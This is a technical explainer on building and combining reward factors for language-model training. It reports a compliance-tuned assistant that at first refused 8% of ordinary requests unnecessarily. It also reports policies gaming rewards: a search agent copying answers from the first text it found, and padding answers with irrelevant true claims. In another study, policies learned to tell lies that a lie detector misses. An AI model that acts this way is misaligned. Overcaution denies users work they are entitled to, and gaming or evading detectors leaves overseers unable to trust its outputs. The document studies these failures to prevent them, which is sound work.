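A sum lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. A product makes this harder because it responds to proportional changes. Raising harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the product by 1.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.125. The policy therefore gains most by improving the lowest-scoring factor.

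But the product needs scores with a meaningful zero. If someone adds 1 to every harmlessness score, the sum still prefers A by 0.1, but the products become 1.08 for A and 0.75 for B, so the product now prefers A instead of B. Heads trained with the Bradley–Terry loss have an arbitrary zero, so multiplying their scores makes little sense without further calibration. Negative scores are worse, since two of them multiply to a positive number. A gate's threshold is also meaningless until someone fixes the zero point.

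The gate also gives the policy no guidance below the threshold. Answers with harmlessness scores of 0.1 and 0.3 both fail, so the policy can't learn that the second is better.

Safe RLHF (2023) brought the multiplier method to language models. It trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on harmlessness comparisons, then adjusts the multiplier as the policy learns. The developer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight, but the constraint applies to an average. In the example, a policy that gives answer A a third of the time and B otherwise has an average harmlessness of exactly 0.4, so it satisfies the constraint even though a third of its answers would fail the gate.

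### Why the written weights aren't the real ones

Equal weights don't give two factors equal influence if one varies more than the other. A factor's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation, w_k·σ_k. Suppose factuality scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, factuality accounts for 90% of the variance of their sum.

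Dividing each score by its standard deviation, as Go and colleagues did before fitting their regression, puts the factors on the same scale but doesn't correct for overlap between them. HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness and correctness overlap so much that, after rescaling, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.97, compared with 2 for two identical ratings. If a developer adds harmlessness as a third factor with the same weight, it has less than a third of the influence, because the other two act almost as one factor with double weight.

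The training algorithm can change the balance again. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each compares with the rest. The learning signal for answer i, called its advantage, is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Normalising the total in this way discards the size of the lead. Take two answers and two yes-or-no factors. If one answer passes both checks and the other passes none, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the better answer passes only one check, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantages are again +1 and −1.

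NVIDIA's GDPO (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The answer that passes both checks now gets +2, and the one that passes a single check gets +1. Separate normalisation also stops a factor with a wide scale from drowning out the others, as four answers to one prompt show:

| Factuality | Harmlessness | Advantage from the normalised total | Sum of separately normalised scores |
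|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.12 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.87 | 0 |

The policy learns almost entirely from factuality when it is trained on the total. Normalising each factor separately makes a gap of 0.1 in harmlessness count as much as a gap of 0.8 in factuality. This is appropriate if the harmlessness scores have a narrow range only because of how the head was trained. But if all four answers are about equally harmless and the gap is noise, the policy will learn from the noise. Separate normalisation also gives the fourth answer the same score as the first, although the fourth is mostly false and barely safer.

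### A product inside a sum

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, compares a product directly with a sum. The system is an assistant for financial advisers that answers questions by calling other programs, known as tools, to look up portfolios, funds and market data. It runs on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The total reward adds four parts:

R = R_format + R_correctness + R_efficiency + R_compliance.

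The first three range from 0 to 1. Correctness is itself a product:

R_correctness = S_name × S_coverage × S_parameters.

S_name is 0 if the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. S_coverage is the share of the required tools that it calls, and S_parameters measures whether it fills in their inputs correctly. An answer with one invented tool and otherwise perfect calls gets 0 for correctness, whereas averaging the three scores would give it 0.67.

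Replacing the product of the scores with a sum raised the rate of tool errors from 15% to 22% and lowered task completion by 8 percentage points. Liu found that the policy had learned to offset wrong tools with well-formed inputs. The test used 500 real queries, so if each counts once, the 7-point gap in tool errors is nearly three standard errors, without allowing for variation between training runs. The result also comes from scores with a natural zero, since a program can check whether a tool exists.

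An answer that breaks a financial rule, for example by guaranteeing a return, receives a compliance penalty of 10 points. Even an otherwise perfect answer then totals −7, below any compliant answer. Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was too weak and that 20 gave no further improvement.

GRPO's normalisation may explain why a penalty of 20 didn't help. Suppose that out of eight answers, four total 3, three total 2, and one totals −7 after a penalty of 10 for breaking a rule. That last answer's advantage is −2.62, and a penalty of 20 would lower it only to −2.64. Normalisation doesn't explain why a penalty of 5 was too weak, because it would already lower the advantage to −2.53.

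A large penalty also has a drawback in this example, because one violation removes most of the difference in advantage between good and mediocre answers in the group. The gap between answers that total 3 and answers that total 2 is 0.31. It would have been 2 if the violator had instead been a compliant answer totalling 2.

The gate also depends on its detector, which consists of text patterns and a small classifier. When an adviser asked about a client's withdrawals, one version of the assistant added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and that the adviser should monitor her emotional state. The detector did not flag this, but compliance officers considered it a violation. Further training on 2,038 of their preference pairs helped bring violations down from 12% to 0.8%. At first, it also made the assistant refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily. Adding about 300 pairs that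 favoured helpful answers over overcautious ones and strengthening the penalty for drift cut unnecessary refusals to 1.5%.

### Weights from the spread of the ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set fixed weights for safety rules without further training. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on each of ten rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of discrimination. When a rule's ratings were widely scattered (high entropy), they tended to be less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

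The weights follow from the entropy H_k of each rule's ratings:

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ), with τ = 2.

Suppose one rule gives the top rating to 90% of answers and the next rating to the other 10%. Its entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. Another rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels and has an entropy of 1.61. The first rule then gets a weight of 0.66 and the second a weight of 0.34.

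Li and colleagues tested their rule on the safety part of RewardBench, using an 8-billion-parameter model with one head per rule.

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 86.0% |
| From entropy | 88.5% |

The entropy weights beat equal weights by 22 of the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench. Seventeen of those 22 come from one test, Do Not Answer, where the right choice is usually a refusal. On requests that a chatbot should answer, the gating network scored slightly higher than the entropy weights (73.6% against 72.4%). With a different starting model, the entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

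Low entropy is a risky proxy for reliability. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, though it can't distinguish any two answers. A yes-or-no rule that passes every preferred answer and fails every rejected one has the highest possible entropy, because half its ratings are yes and half are no. Li and colleagues prove that a useless rule receives almost no weight in ordinary training, but they define "useless" as not rating the better answers higher, and a high-entropy rule may still rate them higher.

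The entropy weights may work partly by correcting for differences in scale between rules. If the five rating levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the second rule in the example has 4.7 times the standard deviation of the first. With equal weights it would have 4.7 times the influence, and the entropy weights reduce this to 2.5 times. Standardising the scores would remove the difference, but the main comparisons don't include that baseline.

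### The reward as a product of classifiers

Bhalla and colleagues start from the formula for the ideal trained policy, in which an answer's probability grows with exp(r/β). They suppose that the reward stands for several concepts, each with a classifier c_i that gives the probability that an answer shows the concept. Then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · Π c_i(x, y)^(1/β), which means r = Σ log c_i.

Multiplying classifier probabilities is therefore equivalent to adding their logarithms as rewards. If the scores of answers A and B are probabilities, B's product is 1.39 times A's. Training then multiplies the odds of B relative to A by 1.39 at β = 1, and by about 27 at β = 0.1.

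The formula treats the concepts as independent, but they often aren't. Bold text and tables, for example, tend to occur together, and both classifiers may partly detect formatting in general. If they do, subtracting one term also removes part of the other.

When concepts are independent, we can remove an unwanted concept c by subtracting a multiple of its score s from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs. Because s estimates log c, this divides the policy's preference by c^λ. A negative λ strengthens the concept. The score can come from a sparse-autoencoder feature, a probe, or a direction in representation space.

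Bhalla and colleagues compare this correction, called reward shaping, with three alternatives:

- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the policy's internal activations during training.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, such as "State all claims with definitive, authoritative confidence".
- Data filtering removes examples, or single words, that show the concept.

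It seems odd to encourage a behaviour in order to prevent it. The reason lies in the loss. These experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own change in log-probability serves as the reward. Write Δ_policy for the chosen answer's lead in that reward and Δ_concept for its lead in the concept score. The corrected loss is

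L = −log σ(β·Δ_policy + λ·Δ_concept).

At the start of training Δ_policy is 0, and ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards the chosen answer with a strength of 0.5. If the concept term already contributes 2, the push falls to 0.12, because the concept accounts for most of the choice and the policy has less left to learn. Steering and prompting supply the concept from outside during training, and developers remove it afterwards.

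In the test with planted traits, about 5% of the preference pairs, or 13,680, favoured answers with the trait. One trait was weaving the word "goblin" into explanations, and it appeared in half of the outputs on a set of benchmark tasks. Reward shaping, steering and prompting reduced the traits fairly consistently. Filtering out single words did worse on broad traits such as formality, which don't depend on a few particular words.

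### What happened on ordinary data

The more demanding tests used Dolci, a public dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues first used sparse-autoencoder features to predict what a model would learn from these data through DPO. Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's outputs changed. The predictions also revealed that some pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests.

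After DPO, models refused fewer harmful requests, but they also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement. A useful correction would restore refusals of harmful requests without restoring refusals of harmless ones. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping did this with any consistency. Reward shaping could also make models safer than the data alone would have, while filtering can only block what models learn from the data. This is possible because λ can be set higher than needed to cancel the unwanted signal.

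Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit here, and the researchers dropped it. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers made the refusal direction less effective, as though the model had learned to bypass it. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, because some of them were the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

DPO on Dolci also increased the use of bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. The researchers corrected for one attribute at a time and counted all five by searching the text. Reward shaping and word filtering most reliably brought the rates back towards their earlier levels, mostly with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But correcting for one attribute usually reduced the others too.

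The size of this side effect depended on the source of the score. A linear probe trained to detect bold text, for example, tended to detect formatting in general. Sparse features were more selective but removed less of the target, possibly because the autoencoder has several features for bold text in different contexts and the correction used only some of them. Honesty and factuality overlap in the same way, so reducing the weight of one could easily weaken the other.

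Corrections for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) mostly failed. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and raising λ reduced sycophancy only to about that level. Larger values of λ lowered accuracy on other tasks without reducing sycophancy further.

The researchers' sycophancy direction identified sycophantic answers with an F1 of 0.97 on 200 held-out prompts, so the score itself wasn't obviously bad. The researchers suspect that the preference data contain too little signal. The loss supports this explanation, because Δ_concept is near zero when the chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic, so multiplying it by λ has little effect.

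The researchers also had difficulty reducing four narrower behaviours: flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links to sensitive resources. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Playfulness was easy to increase, but accuracy on other tasks fell roughly in proportion to λ.

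Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the independence assumption. They suggest future methods should represent how concepts are nested, so a developer could make the model use fewer tables without changing other formatting, or agree less with false premises without becoming rude.

### Editing the head

A developer can also apply a correction to a reward model after training it. If the unwanted score is itself linear, s = v·h, then

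r − λs = w·h − λ(v·h) = (w − λv)·h.

Subtracting the score is the same as subtracting a vector v from the head. ArmoRM corrects for verbosity this way, with the verbosity head as v.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, apply it to ordinary single-score reward models. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that should score lower. In the legal and professional pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote the good answer to introduce one fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The edit then takes four steps:

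1. Choose the three or four professional faults that mislead the reward model most often.
2. For each fault, collect the training pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher, and average the difference h_hacked − h_good to get a direction.
3. Combine these directions into a projection P, which picks out the part of any vector that lies along them.
4. Replace the head with w_new = w − αPw, where α sets the strength.

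If w = (1, 0.5) and there is a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of w onto v is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1, the new head is (0.4, −0.3), and moving an answer along v no longer changes its reward. With α = 1.25, the head becomes (0.25, −0.5), and each unit an answer moves along v lowers its reward by 0.25 points.

The strengths chosen for the eight models tested ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. Because all are above 1, HARVE reverses these directions' effect on the reward instead of only removing it. At α = 2.5, a direction that used to add one point to the reward subtracts 1.5. If the direction also contains legitimate qualities, such as fluent writing, the edited model penalises those too.

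Each figure is the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher, averaged over the eight models. The middle column shows the better of two versions fine-tuned on the same examples mixed with general preference data.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted faults | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other faults | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

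The paper's text gives smaller gains over the original, 21.1 points on the targeted faults and 2.4 on RM-Bench. HARVE was clearly best on the targeted faults, but fine-tuning did better on the others, where three of the eight edited models got worse. Much of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from one model, RM-Mistral-7B, which improved by 20.7 points. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't a fully independent test.

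The average results obscure some large trade-offs between domains. On hard pairs, the edit raised GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on chat from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered its accuracy on maths from 36.2% to 28.9%. A developer would want to know about the drop in maths accuracy before using the edited model to train a maths tutor.

Liu and colleagues also found that the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with a direction for style and elaboration. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points, removing only the rest of each direction raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the features interact.

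A simpler explanation is possible, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose a hacked answer gains 0.5 points from style and 0.5 from something else, while the good answer gains 0.3 from substance. Removing only one of the hacked answer's advantages still leaves it ahead by 0.2, but removing both puts the good answer ahead, even though the two advantages don't interact.

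The edit needs no further training and adds no computation to scoring. But it requires access to the head and to h, so it can't be applied to closed models. No one has yet reported training a policy against a HARVE-edited reward.

### Switching off format features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, intervene earlier in the network. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and a plain version of each with the same words. A sparse autoencoder, already trained on the underlying language model, supplied the features. The researchers looked for features that responded more to the formatted version and did so consistently:

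score = average difference / (variability of the difference + ε),

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They selected the ten best features from the first ten layers. Whenever the reward model reads an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and rebuilds the activations from what remains. Most of the leading candidates came from layers 1 to 3, and one of them responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

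RM-Bench suits this test because it pairs the same right and wrong answers in different styles. The right answer has the more attractive style in the easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in the normal pairs, and the less attractive style in the hard pairs. The averages below cover six reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

| Pairs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
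| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |
| All | 69.5% | 69.9% | +0.4 |

The loss on easy pairs is partly intended, since the models had been getting some of them right because of formatting. If style had no effect, accuracy would be about the same on easy and hard pairs. The gap shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so most of it remained. RM-Bench's styles also differ in length and detail, which the ten features don't target.

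Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every answer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that separating the features with an autoencoder is essential, but projecting out the format direction, as HARVE does at the head, would have been a fairer comparison. Subtracting the same vector from both answers in a pair would leave their comparison unchanged in a purely linear model, so the drop in accuracy must come from pushing the activations into a range where the later layers behave differently.

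The method also raised the accuracy of a reward model from another family on hard pairs, from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a separate test, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

Features chosen for one reward model were less safe to use on another. Sun and colleagues selected format features on a Skywork model and switched them off in the other five, which share its architecture. Accuracy on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, rose in all five models, but overall accuracy fell in four. The most extreme case was a reward model from the Tulu series, whose accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs. This left it more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones and lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

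## What happens when a model is trained against these factors

Ranking a fixed set of answers tests a reward factor only on the mistakes those answers contain. Training a policy against the factor is a harder test, because training favours any answer that scores well, including kinds that nobody anticipated when building the reward.

### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick that earns the highest reward but makes the answer bad. Best-of-n sampling selects such an answer whenever one appears among the n candidates, which happens 4% of the time with n = 4, 15% with n = 16 and 92% with n = 256. The best ordinary answer also tends to improve as n grows, so average quality can rise at first and then fall, while the reward rises throughout.

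Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth. They then trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

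Go and colleagues used this set-up to test their compositional models, which add up a language model's ratings of named qualities. Their gold models were two public reward models trained on much more data than the proxies. A small policy generated 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, and each proxy selected the best of n answers. As n grew, the proxy's score increasingly exceeded the gold score for every kind of reward model, but the gap was smaller for the compositional models and appeared at larger n. GPT-3.5 was too costly to run beyond n = 16, so the results for larger n come from the version that uses Flan-T5.

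The pairs of models that Go and colleagues trained on separate data help explain the difference. When one model of a pair selected the answers and the other scored them, their scores diverged much more as n grew for ordinary reward models than for compositional ones. Much of what a policy can exploit in an ordinary reward model therefore seems to come from chance patterns in its training sample. A compositional model has only 14 coefficients, so it can fit few such patterns.

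This advantage may come more from the small number of coefficients than from the named qualities, since the experiments didn't include a model with 14 unnamed features. The test also can't reveal faults that two compositional models share. Both use ratings from the same language model, so if it wrongly gives curt answers low factuality ratings, both will have the same error.

Best-of-n sampling also applies fairly weak optimization pressure, because it chooses among answers that the starting policy would write anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

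### Why separate factors can help or hurt

With separate scores, a developer can see which part of a reward is rising. If the total goes up by 0.6 during training, the developer might find that politeness rose by 0.7 while factuality fell by 0.1, and can stop the run. But splitting the reward can also create an easier target, because training on a weighted sum improves whichever factor is easiest to raise, even if it is the least important one.

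Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening to a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter language model that looks up texts to answer questions. The reward had five parts. The agent earned points for correctness (how much its answer overlapped with a reference answer) and grounding (how well the texts it had found supported its answer). It lost points for searching often, repeating searches and formatting search commands wrongly.

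At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the reward had climbed to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The grounding score was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. An agent can reach both figures by taking its answer from the first text it finds, whether or not that answer is right. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

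Correctness was one of the five parts, so a log of the separate scores might have revealed the problem. In practice, Verma noticed it only in the held-out accuracy. The remedy was to make the other four parts count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

R = c + c·σ(c)·b.

Here c is correctness, from 0 to 1, and b is the sum of the other four parts. Suppose a wrong answer has c = 0 and b = 0.6, and a partly correct one has c = 0.5 and b = 0. A plain sum scores the wrong answer higher, at 0.6 versus 0.5. The gated formula scores the wrong answer 0 and the partly correct one 0.5, because it gives b a weight that rises with correctness, from 0 at c = 0 to 31% at c = 0.5 and 73% at c = 1.

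The formula also cancels behavioural penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that answers wrongly after twenty repeated searches scores 0, the same as one that answers wrongly after a single search. If nearly all answers are wrong, the four behavioural parts contribute almost nothing to training.

Training on correctness alone, without those parts, didn't work either. The agent began to search excessively and collapsed by about step 600. A run that used the plain sum instead of the gate didn't collapse, but its results were worse. Verma suggests that several different signals are less likely to all stop being informative at the same time. Under GRPO, for example, the policy learns nothing from four answers with the same correctness score unless they differ in some other part of the reward.

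The size of these effects is uncertain. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The tests that removed one behavioural part at a time were unfinished.

### Factuality: true statements about the wrong thing

Checking a long answer for factuality takes several steps. VeriScore, an automatic checker from 2024, extracts an answer's claims, searches the web for evidence about each one and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made the checker fast enough for reinforcement learning. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward

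R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. W is 1 if the original model, acting as judge, judges the answer better than one of its own, and 0 otherwise. The terms therefore reward precision, detail and relevance.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

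| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

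Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points but made the answers worse overall. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but GPT-4o rated the answers even lower. A developer tracking only those two factors would have missed the decline. The model had learned to add true but general statements that were barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

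The relevance reward largely fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Its judge also considers general quality, so the reward measures more than relevance. It covers much of what precision and detail leave out, just as the residual channel of a concept bottleneck model carries information that the named concepts miss.

Rewarding precision alone surprisingly increased the number of supported claims, even though a single correct claim is easier to produce than fifty. The 1 in the formula's denominator may explain the increase. Chen and colleagues put it there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers. With no errors, one correct claim scores 0.5, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

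The weights also help explain why gaming returned in the last row. Going from 30 supported claims to 44 raises log(1 + F) by 0.37, which adds 0.037 points to the reward at λ = 0.1. Winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 points. The policy can therefore gain from adding those 14 claims as long as they lower its chance of winning by less than 37 percentage points. At λ = 0.01, that limit is less than 4 percentage points.

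The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues applied DPO to fixed pairs of answers of similar length, with the more precise answer in each pair marked as preferred. Precision rose by 22.8 points, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 37.8% of the time.

The final evaluation used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o, so the judges were different models from those used in training. But the method of extracting and checking claims was the same, and a policy could learn to exploit its weaknesses. No people checked the results, and the reason given was an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

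### Rewards from inside the model

Web searches and large judges are expensive, and a model's own activations may already contain some of the same information. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use them to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the model's claims with the help of web search. They then trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels from the activations of a frozen copy of the model:

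- The localisation probe marks the parts of an answer that make checkable claims.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
- The retraction probe scores the model's attempts to withdraw a claim.
- The correction probe scores its attempts to replace a claim with a true one.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy must choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and then write a suitable passage. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the policy might have withdrawn everything. Prasad and colleagues prevented this with a multiplier that steers the ratio of corrections to withdrawals towards 60 to 40.

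The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for the trained policy combined with a monitoring system. As the policy writes, the probes flag suspect claims, the policy drafts 32 responses to each, and the system inserts the best one into the answer. Of the 58 points, 35 come from the rest of the answer becoming more careful after corrections are inserted, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained policy hallucinating less. An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

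The policy achieved its 10% while making about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6). With Gemini as the judge, the policy's answers beat the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so general quality seems about the same. Scores on ten standard benchmarks also changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

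Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim. Responses chosen using the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. Probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The frozen copy gives some protection against gaming. If the probes read the policy's own activations during training, the policy could learn to change those activations without changing its claims. Because the probes read the frozen model's activations on the policy's text, only the text can affect the reward. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the probes in 360 steps, though they say longer training might change this. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any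 systematic error in its judgments would affect both. The monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the main test.

### Lie detectors and honesty

These probes learned to predict whether a claim is true. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) instead use a probe as an honesty factor and ask whether training produces an honest model or one whose lies go undetected. They put the truth in the prompt so that they don't have to determine what the model believes. In one example, the prompt includes a system log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if the prompt directly contradicts it.

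The dataset contains about 65,000 such examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. They simulated annotators who give an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these annotators prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5% for the second figure.

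If the detector catches a share t of all lies, and the policy can't tell which ones, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

If a detector catches more than a third of lies, a policy that lies indiscriminately should receive less reward on average than the 1 point for telling the truth. All the detectors in the main tests caught more than a third. Yet with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, policies trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

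Three conditions led to more honest policies:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The detector catches more than 90% of lies | With a 95% detector, a GRPO policy lied in 8% of its answers |
| Training uses fixed pairs of answers (DPO) | Policies lied in under 25% of their answers with realistic detectors, and in 15% with an 82% detector |
| A strong penalty keeps the policy close to an honest starting model | With a detector that caught about 70%, lying under GRPO fell towards zero as the penalty rose |

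DPO probably helps because the policy doesn't generate new answers during training, so it has little opportunity to learn what the detector misses. A small increase in false alarms, from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers, raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector it was trained against.

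This policy may have behaved differently from Goodfire's because the rest of its reward was different. Here the simulated annotators preferred lies they didn't notice, so the policy could earn more reward by evading the detector. Nothing in Goodfire's reward was designed to favour false claims. A developer who adds an honesty factor should therefore check whether the other factors reward dishonesty, as a factor for user approval might.

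These results come from one dataset and simulated annotators, and the starting model had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to improve as models grow, but also expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected lies. They doubt that a strong penalty for drift would be practical for the most advanced models, because developers increasingly use weaker penalties in training reasoning models.

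### Splitting a reward against sycophancy

A model can also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a five-term reward. The starting model answers each question twice, once with evidence that supports an opinion and once with evidence that opposes it. The researchers then add a claim from an authority who holds the opinion, at three levels of pressure, and train the policy on these prompts. A separate classifier judges whether the policy's answer follows from the answer without pressure, contradicts it or does neither.

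The answers given without pressure are close to what Ren and colleagues count as a model's beliefs, so the reward uses information about the model that an ordinary reward model doesn't have. But because those answers come from the starting model, they may stop representing the policy's beliefs as training changes it.

The table lists the five terms and shows how Llama-3.1-8B changed when Mohsin and colleagues removed each one. The last column gives the measure that worsened most, with its value first for all five terms and then without the removed term.

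| Term | Failure it should block | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Giving in to an authority | Shift under pressure: 0.031 → 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Ignoring the evidence | Consistency with the answer without pressure: 0.182 → 0.093 |
| Position consistency | Staying neutral when the evidence contradicts the authority | Difference between answers to opposing evidence: 0.421 → 0.243 |
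| Agreement penalty | Hedging or agreeing by default | Generic agreement: 0.000 → 0.287 |
| Factual correctness (maths and physics only) | Getting facts wrong | Consistency with the answer without pressure: 0.182 → 0.152 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that each term controls a separate aspect of behaviour. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the measures use much the same calculations as the terms, so removing a term should affect its matching measure. Factual correctness also has exactly the same formula as context fidelity, so on maths and physics questions it only gives that score more weight. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the authority and agreeing is correct.

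The results for Llama-3.1 need particular caution. Its shift under pressure on factual questions was 0.030 before any training, rose to 0.143 after preliminary fine-tuning, and fell to 0.031 after training with the five-term reward, so the reward mostly reversed the increase from fine-tuning. The other six models did improve on this measure. Llama-3.1's scores after training are also identical for factual and opinion questions, to four decimal places on all four measures. They differed before training, so the match suggests a copying error.

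SycophancyEval, an existing test with forms of pressure that didn't appear in training, offers better evidence. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama-3.1, but stayed above 50% in every model. On another benchmark, the models got no better at challenging how a user framed a question and were no less sycophantic about moral judgments.

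This reward could also be gamed. In an early version, the policy shifted towards short, noncommittal answers, and the average length fell below 60 tokens by step 400. When all the answers in a group are equally vague, they earn nearly the same reward, which gives GRPO no useful training signal. The preliminary fine-tuning and a strong penalty for drift prevented this.

### Rewarding an admission separately

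In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described another way to separate honesty from the rest of the reward. The model first answers a request, then writes a confession, a report on how well its answer complied. The reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest.

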